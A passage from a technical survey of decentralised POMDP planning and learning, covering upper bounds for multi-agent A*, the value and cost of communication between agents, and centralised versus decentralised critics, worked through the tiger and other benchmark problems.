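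The differences in the last column are values of information, because the team re-plans each time it learns more. Pooling one step late is worth 3.62, removing the delay adds 4.20, and learning the tiger's position adds 24.98. A single controller with both microphones could not recover that last gain, so about three-quarters of the gap between 5.19 and 38 is not due to decentralisation. Decentralisation accounts for the other 7.82, which is also the most reward the team should give up for a perfect radio link throughout the run.

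The three-step plan is optimal, so the whole gap of 3.62 between its value and $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ comes from the looseness of the bound. An evaluator who knew only the plan and $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ would conclude that a better plan might gain up to 3.62.

### Actions that the bounds misprice

Planners also use these functions to choose between actions, and for that purpose a large error matters less than an uneven one. The third step of the four-step tiger problem shows how uneven the errors can be. Both agents have listened twice. They can now open a door if their two sounds match, or they can listen a third time and decide at the last step. The table gives the value of the last two steps under each choice:

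| Valuation | Open after two matching sounds | Listen again |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable by the real team | 7.19 | 8.80 |
| $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ | 7.19 | 15.02 |
| $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ | 8.15 | 16.68 |
| $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ | 29.19 | 18.00 |

Listening again is the better choice, but $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ ranks it well below opening. Under that relaxation, the agents learn the tiger's position before the last step whatever they do, so both choices have the same future value of 20. They differ only in immediate reward, which is 9.19 for opening and −2 for listening. Oliehoek and Spaan note that researchers had already observed this weakness with single agents, where $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ undervalues actions that gather information.

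$Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ does include the value of learning about the tiger, but not the value of the agents learning about each other, since it assumes that they already share everything. Suppose that radio transmitter 2 can flash a lamp before the time slot begins, and each flash reduces the reward by 0.1. If it flashes whenever its buffer is empty, transmitter 1 knows when the channel is free. The team then earns 0.84 minus an average of 0.04 for the lamp, or 0.80. Without the lamp it can earn only 0.60. $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ assigns 0.80 to flashing and 0.84 to not flashing, because it assumes that transmitter 1 would know about the empty buffer anyway. $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ has the same error here, because it assumes that transmitter 1 learns about the buffer one step late, which is still in time for the slot.

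### Searching with an upper bound

Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein introduced multi-agent A* in 2005 to turn such bounds into an exact planning method. The search keeps a pool of partial joint policies, which contain decision rules for only the first few steps. Each partial policy's score is the exact expected reward for those steps plus an upper bound on the reward for the remaining steps. In each round, the search takes the highest-scoring one from the pool and extends it by one step in every possible way. A complete joint policy's score is its true value, so whenever the search produces one, it discards every partial policy that does not score higher than the best complete policy so far. When the pool is empty, the best complete policy is optimal. The search cannot have discarded the beginning of a better one, because a partial policy's score is never lower than the value of any complete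 policy that extends it.

The three-step tiger problem shows why a tight bound helps. The first step has nine joint actions. With $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$, listening together scores 13.02 and opening the same door scores −4.19. The optimal policy is worth 5.19, so once the search has found it, it can discard every policy that begins by opening a door. With $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$, opening the same door scores −15 + 40 = 25. Because this exceeds 5.19, the search has to explore what might follow from opening either door.

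Oliehoek and Spaan report 6,651 evaluations with $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ or $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$. This is the smallest number possible (9 + 81 + 6,561), because the search extends only one partial policy at each step. With $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ they report 105,228 evaluations (9 + 3 × 81 + 16 × 6,561), because the search extended three first steps and 16 two-step policies.

At a horizon of four, every three-step policy that the search extends adds 43 million complete policies, so each wrong turn costs far more. These were the results in 2008, on a 3.4 GHz processor:

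| Bound | Policies evaluated | Three-step policies extended | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ | 37.5 billion | 872 | 5 days |
| $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ | 560 million | 13 | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ | 301 million | 7 | 53 minutes |

Computing the bounds took less than a second. The advantage of $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ over $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ varied between problems. When the tiger started on the left with probability 0.8, using $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ instead of $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ reduced the four-step search from 775 million evaluations to 86 million. In a four-step firefighting problem with three houses, the search took 517 million evaluations with either bound.

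### A single pass, and why tighter is not always better

When the full search requires too much computation, a planner can keep only the highest-scoring partial policy at each step. This forward pass always finishes quickly, but it never revisits discarded policies.

In the four-step tiger problem, a forward pass with $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ found a policy worth 3.19, while the other two bounds led to the optimum of 4.80. The cause is the misplaced preference in the table above. The pass with $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ opened a door at the third step because that action scored 29.19, and the best remaining choice at the fourth step was to listen.

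A tighter bound did not always lead to a better policy. When the tiger was more likely to start on the left, forward passes with $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ and $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ both found the optimal four-step policy, but one with $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ missed it. This can happen because a forward pass uses only the ranking of the options. A nearly exact bound that puts two close options in the wrong order can therefore lead to a worse policy than a bound that is 100 too high for every option.

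Keeping more than one partial policy at each step partly protects against such errors. In all of Oliehoek and Spaan's tests, keeping the best two was enough for $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ and $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ to reach the optimum, while $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ sometimes failed to reach it even with five.

### Horizons of a hundred steps

Exact search has since gone well beyond four steps. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, list policy values and upper bounds for the tiger problem that agree to two decimal places at every horizon they tested up to 15. For longer horizons they give up exactness and use two separate searches, one for good policies and one for upper bounds.

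The policy search lets each agent remember only its last few observations, at most three in the experiments. It fixes one agent's action for one remembered sequence at a time, and limits how many partial policies it extends at each time step, so it is certain to reach a complete policy. To score a partial policy, it evaluates the next one to three steps carefully and uses a crude estimate for the rest, either the value with the state visible or the largest possible reward at every remaining step. The second estimate is far too high, but it adds the same amount to every candidate, so it doesn't change their near-term ranking. It led to some of the best policies in the tiger and box-pushing problems.

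To compute upper bounds, Koops and colleagues give the agents the true state at regular intervals, typically every five steps, because the crude estimate would be useless and $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ would take too long. Between revelations, the agents act on private information as usual. Each revelation lets the planner start again from a known state, so the number of situations no longer grows exponentially with the length of the run. Longer intervals usually give a tighter bound but take more computation.

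The table below compares the best policies and bounds at a horizon of 100. The Mars policy comes from Peralez and colleagues, and the others come from Koops and colleagues. The last column gives the value when the state is visible throughout, including at the start.

| Problem | Policy | Upper bound | Gap | State always visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 308.79 | 308.79 | 0.00 | 328.37 |
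| Meeting on a 3 by 3 grid | 94.35 | 94.38 | 0.03 | 94.62 |
| Mars | 255.18 | 265.73 | 10.55 | 288.97 |
| Box pushing | 2,433.51 | 2,453.43 | 19.92 | 2,628.14 |
| Meeting on a 2 by 2 grid | 75.97 | 97.56 | 21.60 | 98.81 |
| Tiger | 170.91 | 206.44 | 35.53 | 2,000.00 |

In the recycling problem, the policy's value and the upper bound agree to two decimal places even over 2,000 steps. For box pushing beyond ten steps, the only earlier bound assumed that the state was always visible, and the new bound is at least nine times closer to the optimum.

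Upper bounds also help in judging policies that were published without one. Peralez and colleagues reported a box-pushing policy worth 2,366.21 over 100 steps. Koops and colleagues found a policy worth 67.30 more, so the first policy is at least that far below the optimum, and the upper bound shows that it is at most 87.22 below. Published bounds also need checking. Koops and colleagues found policies worth more than some of FB-HSVI's upper bounds, so those bounds are invalid.

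Periodic revelation gives a loose bound of 436.73 for the tiger problem. Between horizons of 50 and 100, the bound rises by 23.19 for every five steps. Under the relaxed rules, the agents learn the tiger's position one step after each revelation point, so they listen once for −2, open the treasure door for 20, and follow the ordinary three-step plan for 5.19. The best real policies earn about 9 per five steps over the same horizons. The bound of 206.44 in the table comes from an older solver by Koops and others, which pools the agents' observations only once during planning. In box pushing, that solver ran out of time or memory beyond ten steps.

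The size of a gap as a percentage of the upper bound depends on where the reward scale has its zero. The gap is 0.8% of the upper bound in box pushing and 17% in the tiger problem. A team that acts at random earns about −121 in box pushing and −4,622 in the tiger problem. The two gaps are 0.77% and 0.74% of the distance from random play to the bound.

### Tighter bounds and better policies since 2024

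Any upper bound on the value of the centralised POMDP is also an upper bound for the team, so progress on single-agent bounds carries over to teams. According to *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025), leading single-agent planners start from a bound that assumes the agent learns the state one step late, which is often loose in practice. SARSOP, one of these planners, had smaller remaining gaps and converged faster on many benchmarks when it started from tighter bounds. For a team, however, such improvements cannot bring the bound below $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$. In the three-step tiger problem, that limit is 13.02, more than twice the value the agents can achieve.

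The newest results concern policies. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, give each agent between one and four memory states and improve one agent's policy at a time, which normally leads to a local optimum. To reach better ones, they begin by maximising

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big]$$

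instead of the expected return $\mathbb{E}[X]$. A positive $\lambda$ gives extra weight to high returns, and as $\lambda$ falls to zero the objective becomes the ordinary one.

They illustrate the idea with two agents who earn 2 if both choose action A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ. If each starts by choosing A nine times in ten, A is the best reply for both, and they settle on A. With $\lambda$ above about 0.55, the small chance of earning 6 outweighs the other outcomes, and they settle on B. The method also changes each policy gradually, by mixing the old one with the new. Both features matter in the tiger problem, where agents with risk-seeking alone, or with neither feature, ended up listening forever.

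On some benchmarks, the resulting policies match or beat those of planners that allow more memory. Over 100 steps in the Mars problem, agents that react only to their latest observation earn 252.63 and agents with three memory states earn 253.93, compared with 234.06 for the search by Koops and colleagues. (The paper elsewhere reports 252.63 as the result for two memory states.) In box pushing, agents with no memory earn 2,228.57 and those with four states earn 2,421.33, close to the best known value. Sinha and colleagues conclude that these large problems are easier than their size suggests, because a good policy needs almost no memory, and they call for benchmarks on which memory matters. For the same reason, the small gap in box pushing is limited evidence about planning in general.

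The tiger problem is small but requires memory. Over 100 steps, agents with four memory states earn 152.04, well below the 170.91 that other methods reach. Over 20 steps, agents with three states earn 31.58, more than the 30.37 that Peralez and colleagues found. Agents with four states earn only 30.69. Extra memory cannot lower the best achievable value, so the four-state search stopped at a local optimum. The upper bound for 20 steps is 38.28, and nobody has yet shown where the optimum lies between 31.58 and that bound.

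## Agents that can pay to communicate: what a message is worth

Planners who compute upper bounds give the agents extra information without any penalty. In a real team, sending a message usually uses bandwidth or computation, or reveals something to a competitor. The team therefore needs to know how much the information would raise its return before communicating.

### More information, for better or worse

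The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied teams whose members share a goal but know different things. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) starts from their theory. In the theory's original form, each member sees some function of the state and everyone acts once. An information structure specifies what each member sees. A designer can compare two structures by finding the best joint policy under each.

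Blackwell's theorem ranks some pairs of signals without any calculation, because a garbled signal is never better than the original. Blackwell also proved the converse, so if neither of two signals is a garbled version of the other, each is better for some decision problem. The theorem therefore leaves many pairs unranked, and for those the designer has to calculate what each signal is worth in the problem at hand.

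Giving agents more information can lower the return if their policies stay fixed. Suppose transmitter 1 sends unless it knows that its partner has a packet, and transmitter 2 holds unless it knows that its partner has none. When each sees only its own buffer, transmitter 1 always sends, transmitter 2 always holds, and the return is 0.60. When each sees both buffers, both hold whenever both have packets, and the return falls to 0.48.

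Information can also be useless to the agent that receives it until a partner changes its policy. If transmitter 2 always holds, telling transmitter 1 about its partner's buffer achieves nothing, since the channel is free anyway. The information becomes useful only if transmitter 2 switches to sending whenever it can, because transmitter 1 can then send when its partner's buffer is empty.

### Values that do not add up

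In the three-step tiger problem, the agents could exchange sounds before the second action, before the last action, or both. The table shows what the team can earn if it plans for each arrangement and messages are free:

| What the agents share | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.19 | – |
| Their first sounds, before the second action | 8.82 | 3.62 |
| Only their second sounds, before the last action | 8.82 | 3.62 |
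| Agent 1's two sounds, sent to agent 2 before the last action | 10.27 | 5.08 |
| All four sounds, before the last action | 13.02 | 7.82 |
| Their first sounds before the second action, and everything before the last | 13.02 | 7.82 |

Pooling all information before the last action is worth 7.82, and pooling it before the second action is worth 3.62. Doing both is still worth only 7.82, because the agents listen at the second step whether or not they have already pooled, and the later exchange includes everything they would have learned from the earlier one.

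If each exchange covers only the latest sounds, the two exchanges are instead worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Sharing only the first sounds or only the second is worth 3.62, but sharing both is worth 7.82, compared with a sum of 7.24. The value of a message therefore depends on what else the team will share.

A one-way message provides most of the benefit. If only agent 1 reports its two sounds, the team gains 5.08, and a simultaneous report from agent 2 adds another 2.74. Blackwell's theorem does not rank the one-way report against an exchange of first sounds, because only the report conveys agent 1's second sound and only the exchange conveys agent 2's first. The report is better here, but the exchange would be better if the reward depended only on agent 1's choice of door, since agent 1 learns nothing from its own message.

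### Deciding whether to speak

A planner can compute these averages before the run. During the run, an agent knows its own history but not its partner's, so it has to average over everything its partner may have heard. If the policies are otherwise fixed, the value of sending message $m$ at private history $h_i$ is

$$\Delta(h_i,m)=\sum_{s,h_{-i}}\Pr(s,h_{-i}\mid h_i,\pi)\,\big[V_\pi(s,h;m)-V_\pi(s,h;\varnothing)\big],$$

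where the two terms in brackets are the team's expected future reward if the agent sends $m$ and if it stays silent. The agent should speak if $\Delta$ is greater than the price of the message.

Suppose agent 1 has heard "left" twice and is about to open the right-hand door. Agent 2 will follow the usual three-step plan unless it receives a message, in which case it will open the same door as agent 1.

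| What agent 2 heard | Probability | Reward if agent 1 is silent | Reward if agent 1 speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.701 | 19.93 | 19.93 |
| One of each | 0.255 | 5.68 | 17.89 |
| Right, right | 0.044 | −100 | −15 |

In the last row, agent 2 learns from the message that the four sounds cancel out. It would be better for both agents to listen, but agent 1 is going to open a door, and opening it together carries a smaller average penalty than letting agent 1 open it alone.

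The message changes nothing in 70% of cases, but its average value is still 6.82. More than half of that value comes from the rare case in which the agents would otherwise have opened different doors. If agent 1 has heard one sound from each side, its message is worth nothing, because agent 2 would act the same way with or without it. Agent 1 therefore needs to send a message only after two matching sounds, which happens in 74.5% of runs.

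The agents can reduce messages a little further by giving silence a meaning. If they agree in advance that silence from agent 1 means "left twice", agent 1 has to speak in only 62.75% of runs, and agent 2 learns just as much. Such conventions make communication harder to plan, because the best time to speak depends on how the partner will interpret silence.

### Adding prices to the model

Pynadath and Tambe divide each time step into two stages. The agents first receive observations and choose messages, then read one another's messages and choose actions. Each agent has one policy for messages and another for actions, and the team's reward is the reward for its actions minus a penalty for its messages. Messages arrive instantly and without errors.

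If messages are free, it is optimal for the agents to share every observation, which turns the team's problem into a centralised POMDP. If messages have a cost, the general problem is NEXP-complete, as it is without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein explain that this is because the general problem includes cases where messages cost so much that no agent should ever send one.

The agents must also decide what to send. If every message costs the same and the agents' combined observations reveal the state, each agent need only choose between sending its latest observation and sending nothing. If costs differ, a shorter message may be better. A robot on its way to meet another robot might send only one of its coordinates, or its distance from a landmark that both robots know.

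Some agents can communicate only with their neighbours in a network. *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing* (Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed, 2023) considers such agents when they share their beliefs and value estimates instead of raw observations. They can evaluate a joint policy this way, and their estimates differ from a centralised learner's by a bounded amount.

### Two helicopters and a radar

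Pynadath and Tambe compared rules for communication by simulating an armed escort and a transport helicopter crossing enemy territory. A radar unit is somewhere on the route. The escort can destroy it, but the transport must fly low and at half speed until it knows the radar is gone. The transport may notice this on its own, or the escort can send it a message, which carries a penalty.

Pynadath and Tambe varied both the price of the message and how easily the transport notices the destruction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations. For each, they calculated how much the team loses by following a simple rule instead of having the escort compute $\Delta$ when it destroys the radar:

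| Rule for the escort | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never send | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always send | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

STEAM, an earlier teamwork algorithm by Tambe, multiplies the probability that only some agents notice that a goal has been reached by the cost of the resulting confusion, and sends a message if the product exceeds the price. These estimates are fixed for each combination, so the escort either always sends the message or never does. An escort that computes $\Delta$ can take into account how far the transport still has to fly. Computing $\Delta$ took less than five seconds here, but the computation grows exponentially with the horizon because it sums over possible histories and futures.

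Even the escort that computes $\Delta$ is not optimal. When the transport is likely to notice the destruction, the best policy has the escort wait one step, check from the transport's position whether it has sped up, and send the message only if it has not. Pynadath and Tambe found this policy by searching over all policies. It earned only 0.011 more on average than the escort that computes $\Delta$, and at most 0.120 more.

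### Estimates that ignore other messages

The escort's $\Delta$ is a myopic estimate, meaning that it assumes the present is the only chance to communicate. Raphen Becker, Victor Lesser and Shlomo Zilberstein analysed such estimates in 2005 and described situations in which this assumption leads to poor decisions. The assumption did the helicopters little harm, but the tiger problem shows how it can cause mistakes.

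Suppose the agents can pool everything they have heard, and each exchange subtracts 3 from the team's reward. Before the second action, a myopic team values an exchange at 3.62, so it makes one. A second exchange before the last action is worth 14.8 if the first sounds disagree but only 0.6 if they agree, so the team makes it only when they disagree. After these deductions, the myopic team earns 8.83 on average, while a team that waits and makes one exchange before the last action earns 10.02.

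Agents can also spend too much on messages if each ignores the possibility that its partner will send one. Suppose each message costs 6, and each agent decides separately, just before the last action, whether to report the sounds it has heard. After two matching sounds, each agent values its own message at 6.82, assuming its partner will stay silent. This is more than the message costs, so both agents often pay. The information is worth 7.82 to the team, but the messages cost 8.94 on average, so the team ends up 1.12 worse off than if neither agent could speak. If the agents agree that only agent 1 may speak, the team gains 0.61.

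### Staying synchronised until someone speaks

Finding a good decentralised policy in advance takes a lot of computation. Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2005), in *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions*, move part of that computation to execution. The agents start from a policy for the centralised problem, which is easier to compute. Each agent tracks all the team's possible joint beliefs, with their probabilities, and chooses the joint action that is best across them. The agents leave their private observations out of this choice until one of them communicates, so they all choose the same joint action and cannot miscoordinate. An agent shares its observations when doing so would improve the team's performance. Roth's 2007 thesis, *Execution-time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-agent Teams*, calls the algorithm ACE-PJB, short for Avoiding Coordination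 Errors by reasoning over Possible Joint Beliefs.

In the tiger problem, this safety lowers the team's reward to −6, compared with 5.19 under the best silent plan. With no messages, the two possible positions of the tiger always look equally likely to the team as a whole, so both agents listen at every step. Messages also seem more valuable than they are. If agent 1 has heard "left" twice, sending a message raises the expected reward from −2 to 17.89, a gain of 19.89. The same message was worth 6.82 in a team whose members can act on what they hear privately.

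Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum describe the opposite risk. If agents do use their private observations, their beliefs may diverge, and they may then plan for different joint actions. They cite an algorithm by Chechetka and Sycara that allows this risk and does better than strict coordination in settings where an agent's own observations are the best guide to its action. Agents that follow the three-step tiger plan take the same risk.

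### When certainty is the reward

Some teams only have to gather information. Underwater vehicles, for instance, may survey an area separately and deliver their data when a ship picks them up. In *Multi-agent active information gathering in discrete and continuous-state decentralized POMDPs*, Lauri, Pajarinen and Peters (2020) reward such teams for how certain the joint belief is, measured for example by its negative entropy. In the tiger problem, the entropy is 1 bit when the tiger is equally likely to be on either side and about 0.2 bits when one side has a probability of 97%.

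The ship can compute the joint belief once it has everyone's data. With this kind of reward, the value of a fixed policy is a convex function of the joint belief, whereas with ordinary rewards it is linear. Lauri and colleagues prove this and use it in a planner that repeatedly improves policies of a fixed size. The planner solved problems about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

Standard planners need a reward that depends only on states and actions. *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (Lauri and Oliehoek, 2020) provides one by adding a final step at which each agent predicts the state on its own. The team receives the average of the agents' prediction rewards. Any Dec-POMDP planner can then handle the task without computing joint beliefs.

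The average reward for the agents' separate predictions can be lower than the reward for one prediction that pools their observations. If each agent has listened twice and a correct prediction earns 1, each agent is right with probability 0.85, while an analyst with all four sounds is right with probability 0.94. Lauri and Oliehoek prove that the loss from planning with the separate predictions is bounded. The loss is zero if every agent would make the same prediction as the analyst.

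The loss can affect what the agents choose to observe. Suppose the hidden state is the result of two fair coin tosses, and each agent can look at one coin. If they look at different coins, the analyst always knows the state, but if they look at the same coin, the analyst has to guess the other and is right half the time. Each agent predicts the state correctly half the time in both cases, so the planner in the converted problem has no reason to send them to different coins.

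### When sharing makes planning tractable

Even with free and complete sharing, planning is still PSPACE-hard in general. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, ask what else is needed. Their extra condition is that observations are informative, in the sense that for some $\gamma>0$ and any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\big\|\mathbb{O}^{\top}b-\mathbb{O}^{\top}b'\big\|_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\big\|b-b'\big\|_1.$$

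Here $\mathbb{O}^{\top}b$ is the distribution of joint observations under belief $b$, so the condition requires different beliefs to give noticeably different distributions. When both tiger agents listen, it holds with $\gamma=0.7$. It fails after one of them opens a door, because the sounds that follow carry no information about where the tiger is.

Information sharing and informative observations make planning easier in different ways. Under suitable sharing arrangements, such as a one-step delay, the agents' shared information determines the probabilities of the state and of their private information regardless of their earlier policies, so the planner does not have to consider every past policy. Informative observations let the planner ignore old shared information with little loss. Finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard when only one of these conditions holds, but Liu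 and Zhang find one in quasipolynomial time when both do.

An equilibrium may be only a local optimum for a team, because it rules out only improvements that one agent could make alone. Liu and Zhang need further assumptions to find a nearly optimal joint policy.

In Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, the agents share some information automatically and can pay to share more. The tractable cases are those in which an agent already knows whatever was known to the agents whose actions affect it. Liu and colleagues add three conditions:

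- Agents decide what to share using only what they all know.
- They neither share nor use past actions that had no effect on the state.
- If any one agent's observations are left out, the rest still distinguish between different beliefs.

The problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard in general if any of these conditions is missing. Liu and colleagues give planning and learning algorithms that run in quasipolynomial time for several sharing arrangements when all the conditions hold, observations are informative, and the planner can efficiently choose the decision rules for a single step.

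Under the first of the three conditions, an agent in the tiger problem could no longer speak only after hearing two matching sounds, because its partner does not know whether they match. Agent 1 would have to report every time or never, and the most the team should pay for each report would drop from 6.82 to 5.08. The agents could still exchange their first sounds and then decide together whether to exchange the next ones.

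Liu and colleagues tested their algorithms on the tiger problem and on a problem set on a 3 by 3 grid. The agents automatically shared everything with a one-step delay and could pay to share the rest sooner. These are the average returns after communication costs over 20 training runs:

| Problem and horizon | No extra sharing | Price 0.1 per item | Price 0.05 | Price 0.01 | Everything shared for free |
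|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 4 steps | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Tiger, 10 steps | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid, 4 steps | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid, 10 steps | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

The rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the tiger problem, a simple linear rescaling would give a score of 3.27 to a team that listened four times, more than twice the best four-step result, so the tiger figures can usefully be compared only with one another. They rise steadily as the penalty for sending a message falls.

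Over ten steps on the grid, the team earned 0.15 when it shared everything for free and 0.73 with no extra sharing. Over eight steps, it earned 0.40 and 0.52 respectively. Free information cannot lower the best achievable return, so the algorithm must have failed to find a good policy for the team with more information.

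## Critics that see everything during training

Actor-critic methods train each agent's policy, called the actor, using a critic's estimates of future return. The actor depends only on the agent's private history, but the critic's input can include every agent's observations and the simulator's hidden state.

A critic estimates what one decision was worth, which is question (c). The estimate depends on the critic's input, and more input does not always improve it.

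### From an estimate to a change of policy

Let $\theta_i$ be the adjustable parameters of agent $i$'s policy. A policy-gradient step changes them in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the critic's value for what happened and the average runs over histories and actions that occur as the team acts. The gradient of the logarithm points in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. Multiplying it by $Q$ gives a stronger push to actions with higher values, so over many samples they gain probability at the expense of the others.

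Suppose packets arrive at each radio transmitter with probability 0.6, and a transmitter with a packet sends it half the time. When transmitter 2 has a packet, its partner is silent 70% of the time, so sending earns 0.7 on average and holding earns 0.3. The updates therefore make sending more likely.

The critic learns at the same time. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards the reward just received plus the critic's estimate for the next step. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

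Most methods also subtract a baseline from $Q$. As long as the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action, the average gradient stays the same, and a good baseline makes it less noisy. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which helped to popularise centralised critics in 2018, uses a baseline designed to isolate one agent's contribution. In the form that Amato gives, agent $i$'s advantage is

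$$A_i(h,a)=Q(h,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q(h,a_i',a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The sum is the average value of everything agent $i$ might have done while the others acted as they did. If transmitter 2 sent a packet and its partner was silent, the team earned 1, and holding would have earned 0. The baseline is 0.5 and the advantage is 0.5. If both sent, the advantage is −0.5. Transmitter 2 cannot distinguish these cases when it acts, so its policy can learn only from their average, which is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2.

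### Four critics for one decision

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) compares critics given one of four inputs: one agent's history, the joint history, the true state, or the joint history together with the state. Their differences show up in the four-step tiger problem, where the agents do best to open a door only after three matching sounds.

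Suppose agent 1 has heard "left" twice. The best joint policy requires it to listen again, but now and then, to explore, it opens the right-hand door instead and then listens at the last step. Agent 2 follows the plan throughout. If every critic is exact, they value agent 1's two options as follows, averaged over everything agent 1 does not know:

| Input to the critic | Listening: average value | Listening: standard deviation | Opening: average value |
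|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's history | 10.99 | 0 | −12.71 |
| Joint history | 10.99 | 6.36 | −12.71 |
| Joint history and state | 10.99 | 6.80 | −12.71 |
| State and time step | 8.80 | 0 | 16.48 |

The joint-history critic values listening at 14.66 if agent 2 also heard "left" twice, at 4.62 if it heard one of each, and at −10.78 if it heard "right" twice. The values spread further if the critic also receives the tiger's position. These differences average out, and every critic that receives agent 1's history correctly assigns a higher value to listening than to opening the door. The critic that receives only the state and the time step ranks opening the door higher, although opening it would be a serious mistake.

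### Why a joint-history critic does not improve coordination

The agreement between the critics with access to histories holds in general. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a joint-history critic and a decentralised critic give each agent the same expected gradient. The proof rests on the identity

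$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\big].$$

The averaged joint values satisfy the recursion that defines the decentralised critic's values. That recursion has only one solution, so these averages equal the decentralised critic's values. In the gradient formula, the logarithm depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action, so averaging over the other agents' histories and actions replaces $Q$ with $Q_i$ and changes nothing else.

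Both papers assume critics that have converged to the exact values of the current policies. The 2021 proof also truncates histories to a fixed length and assumes they settle into a stationary distribution. The 2024 version replaces this with a discounted count of how often each history occurs, which is always well defined.

The theorem contradicts a common reason for using centralised critics, that they help agents learn to cooperate. Lyu and her co-authors illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and share a reward:

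| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, actions A, B and C earn agent 1 −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 on average, and earn agent 2 −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both agents therefore shift towards C. A joint critic can learn that choosing A together earns 11, but two-thirds of the time that agent 1 tries A, agent 2 does something else. The update for A averages over those cases, as it would with a decentralised critic.

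In Lyu and colleagues' 50 runs with each type of critic, the agents settled on C, for a reward of 5, while a single controller always found the reward of 11. Agent 2 could have raised the reward to 6 by switching to B, and agent 1 could then have raised it to 7 by doing the same. The agents therefore failed to reach even the nearest pair of actions that neither could improve on alone.

The same difficulty arises over many steps in a task called Move Box, where two agents must push a heavy box together, either to a nearby target worth 10 or to a distant one worth 100. With either type of history-based critic, the agents learned to push it to the nearby target. Exact planners can avoid this outcome if they have a model and enough time, but Amato knows of no method that learns without a model and is guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

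### Correct values that add noise

The expected gradient is the same for both critics, but a learner estimates it from samples. Lyu and colleagues (2021) propose a thought experiment in which two agents each see a random bit and then guess the other's. An agent earns $r$ for a correct guess and $-r$ for a wrong one.

A decentralised critic knows only the agent's own bit and guess, which say nothing about the other bit, so it values every guess at 0. A centralised critic receives both bits and can tell whether the guess is correct. Its value is $r$ or $-r$ with equal probability, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of

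$$\tfrac12 r^2+\tfrac12(-r)^2-0^2=r^2.$$

Each value is correct for its own case, but no policy can use the difference, because the agent cannot distinguish the cases. With $r=10$, the average of 100 such values still has a standard error of 1. COMA's baseline does not reduce this error if the agent guesses at random, because the baseline is then 0 in every case.

In the 2024 version, the agents share a reward of 10 if both are right, 0 if one is right and −10 if neither is. The variance of the centralised critic's value is then 50, while that of the decentralised critic's value is still zero.

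The general proof compares the covariance of single-sample gradients. Up to a positive constant, the joint-history critic's covariance exceeds the decentralised critic's by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_i\,(\nabla\log\pi_i)^{\top}\Big].$$

The variance and the diagonal entries of the matrix that follows it cannot be negative, so the gradient for each policy parameter is at least as noisy with the joint-history critic. Any extra variance comes partly from what the other agents saw and partly from any randomness in their actions.

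In another example, the Morning Game, the noise comes only from the partner's actions. Agent 1 picks cereal or pickles and agent 2 picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If both choose at random, a decentralised critic values cereal at 1.5 and pickles at 0.5. A centralised critic values cereal at 3 or 0 and pickles at 0 or 1, depending on the drink. Across 200 training runs with each critic, the gradient's variance within a run was zero with the decentralised critic but not with the centralised one.

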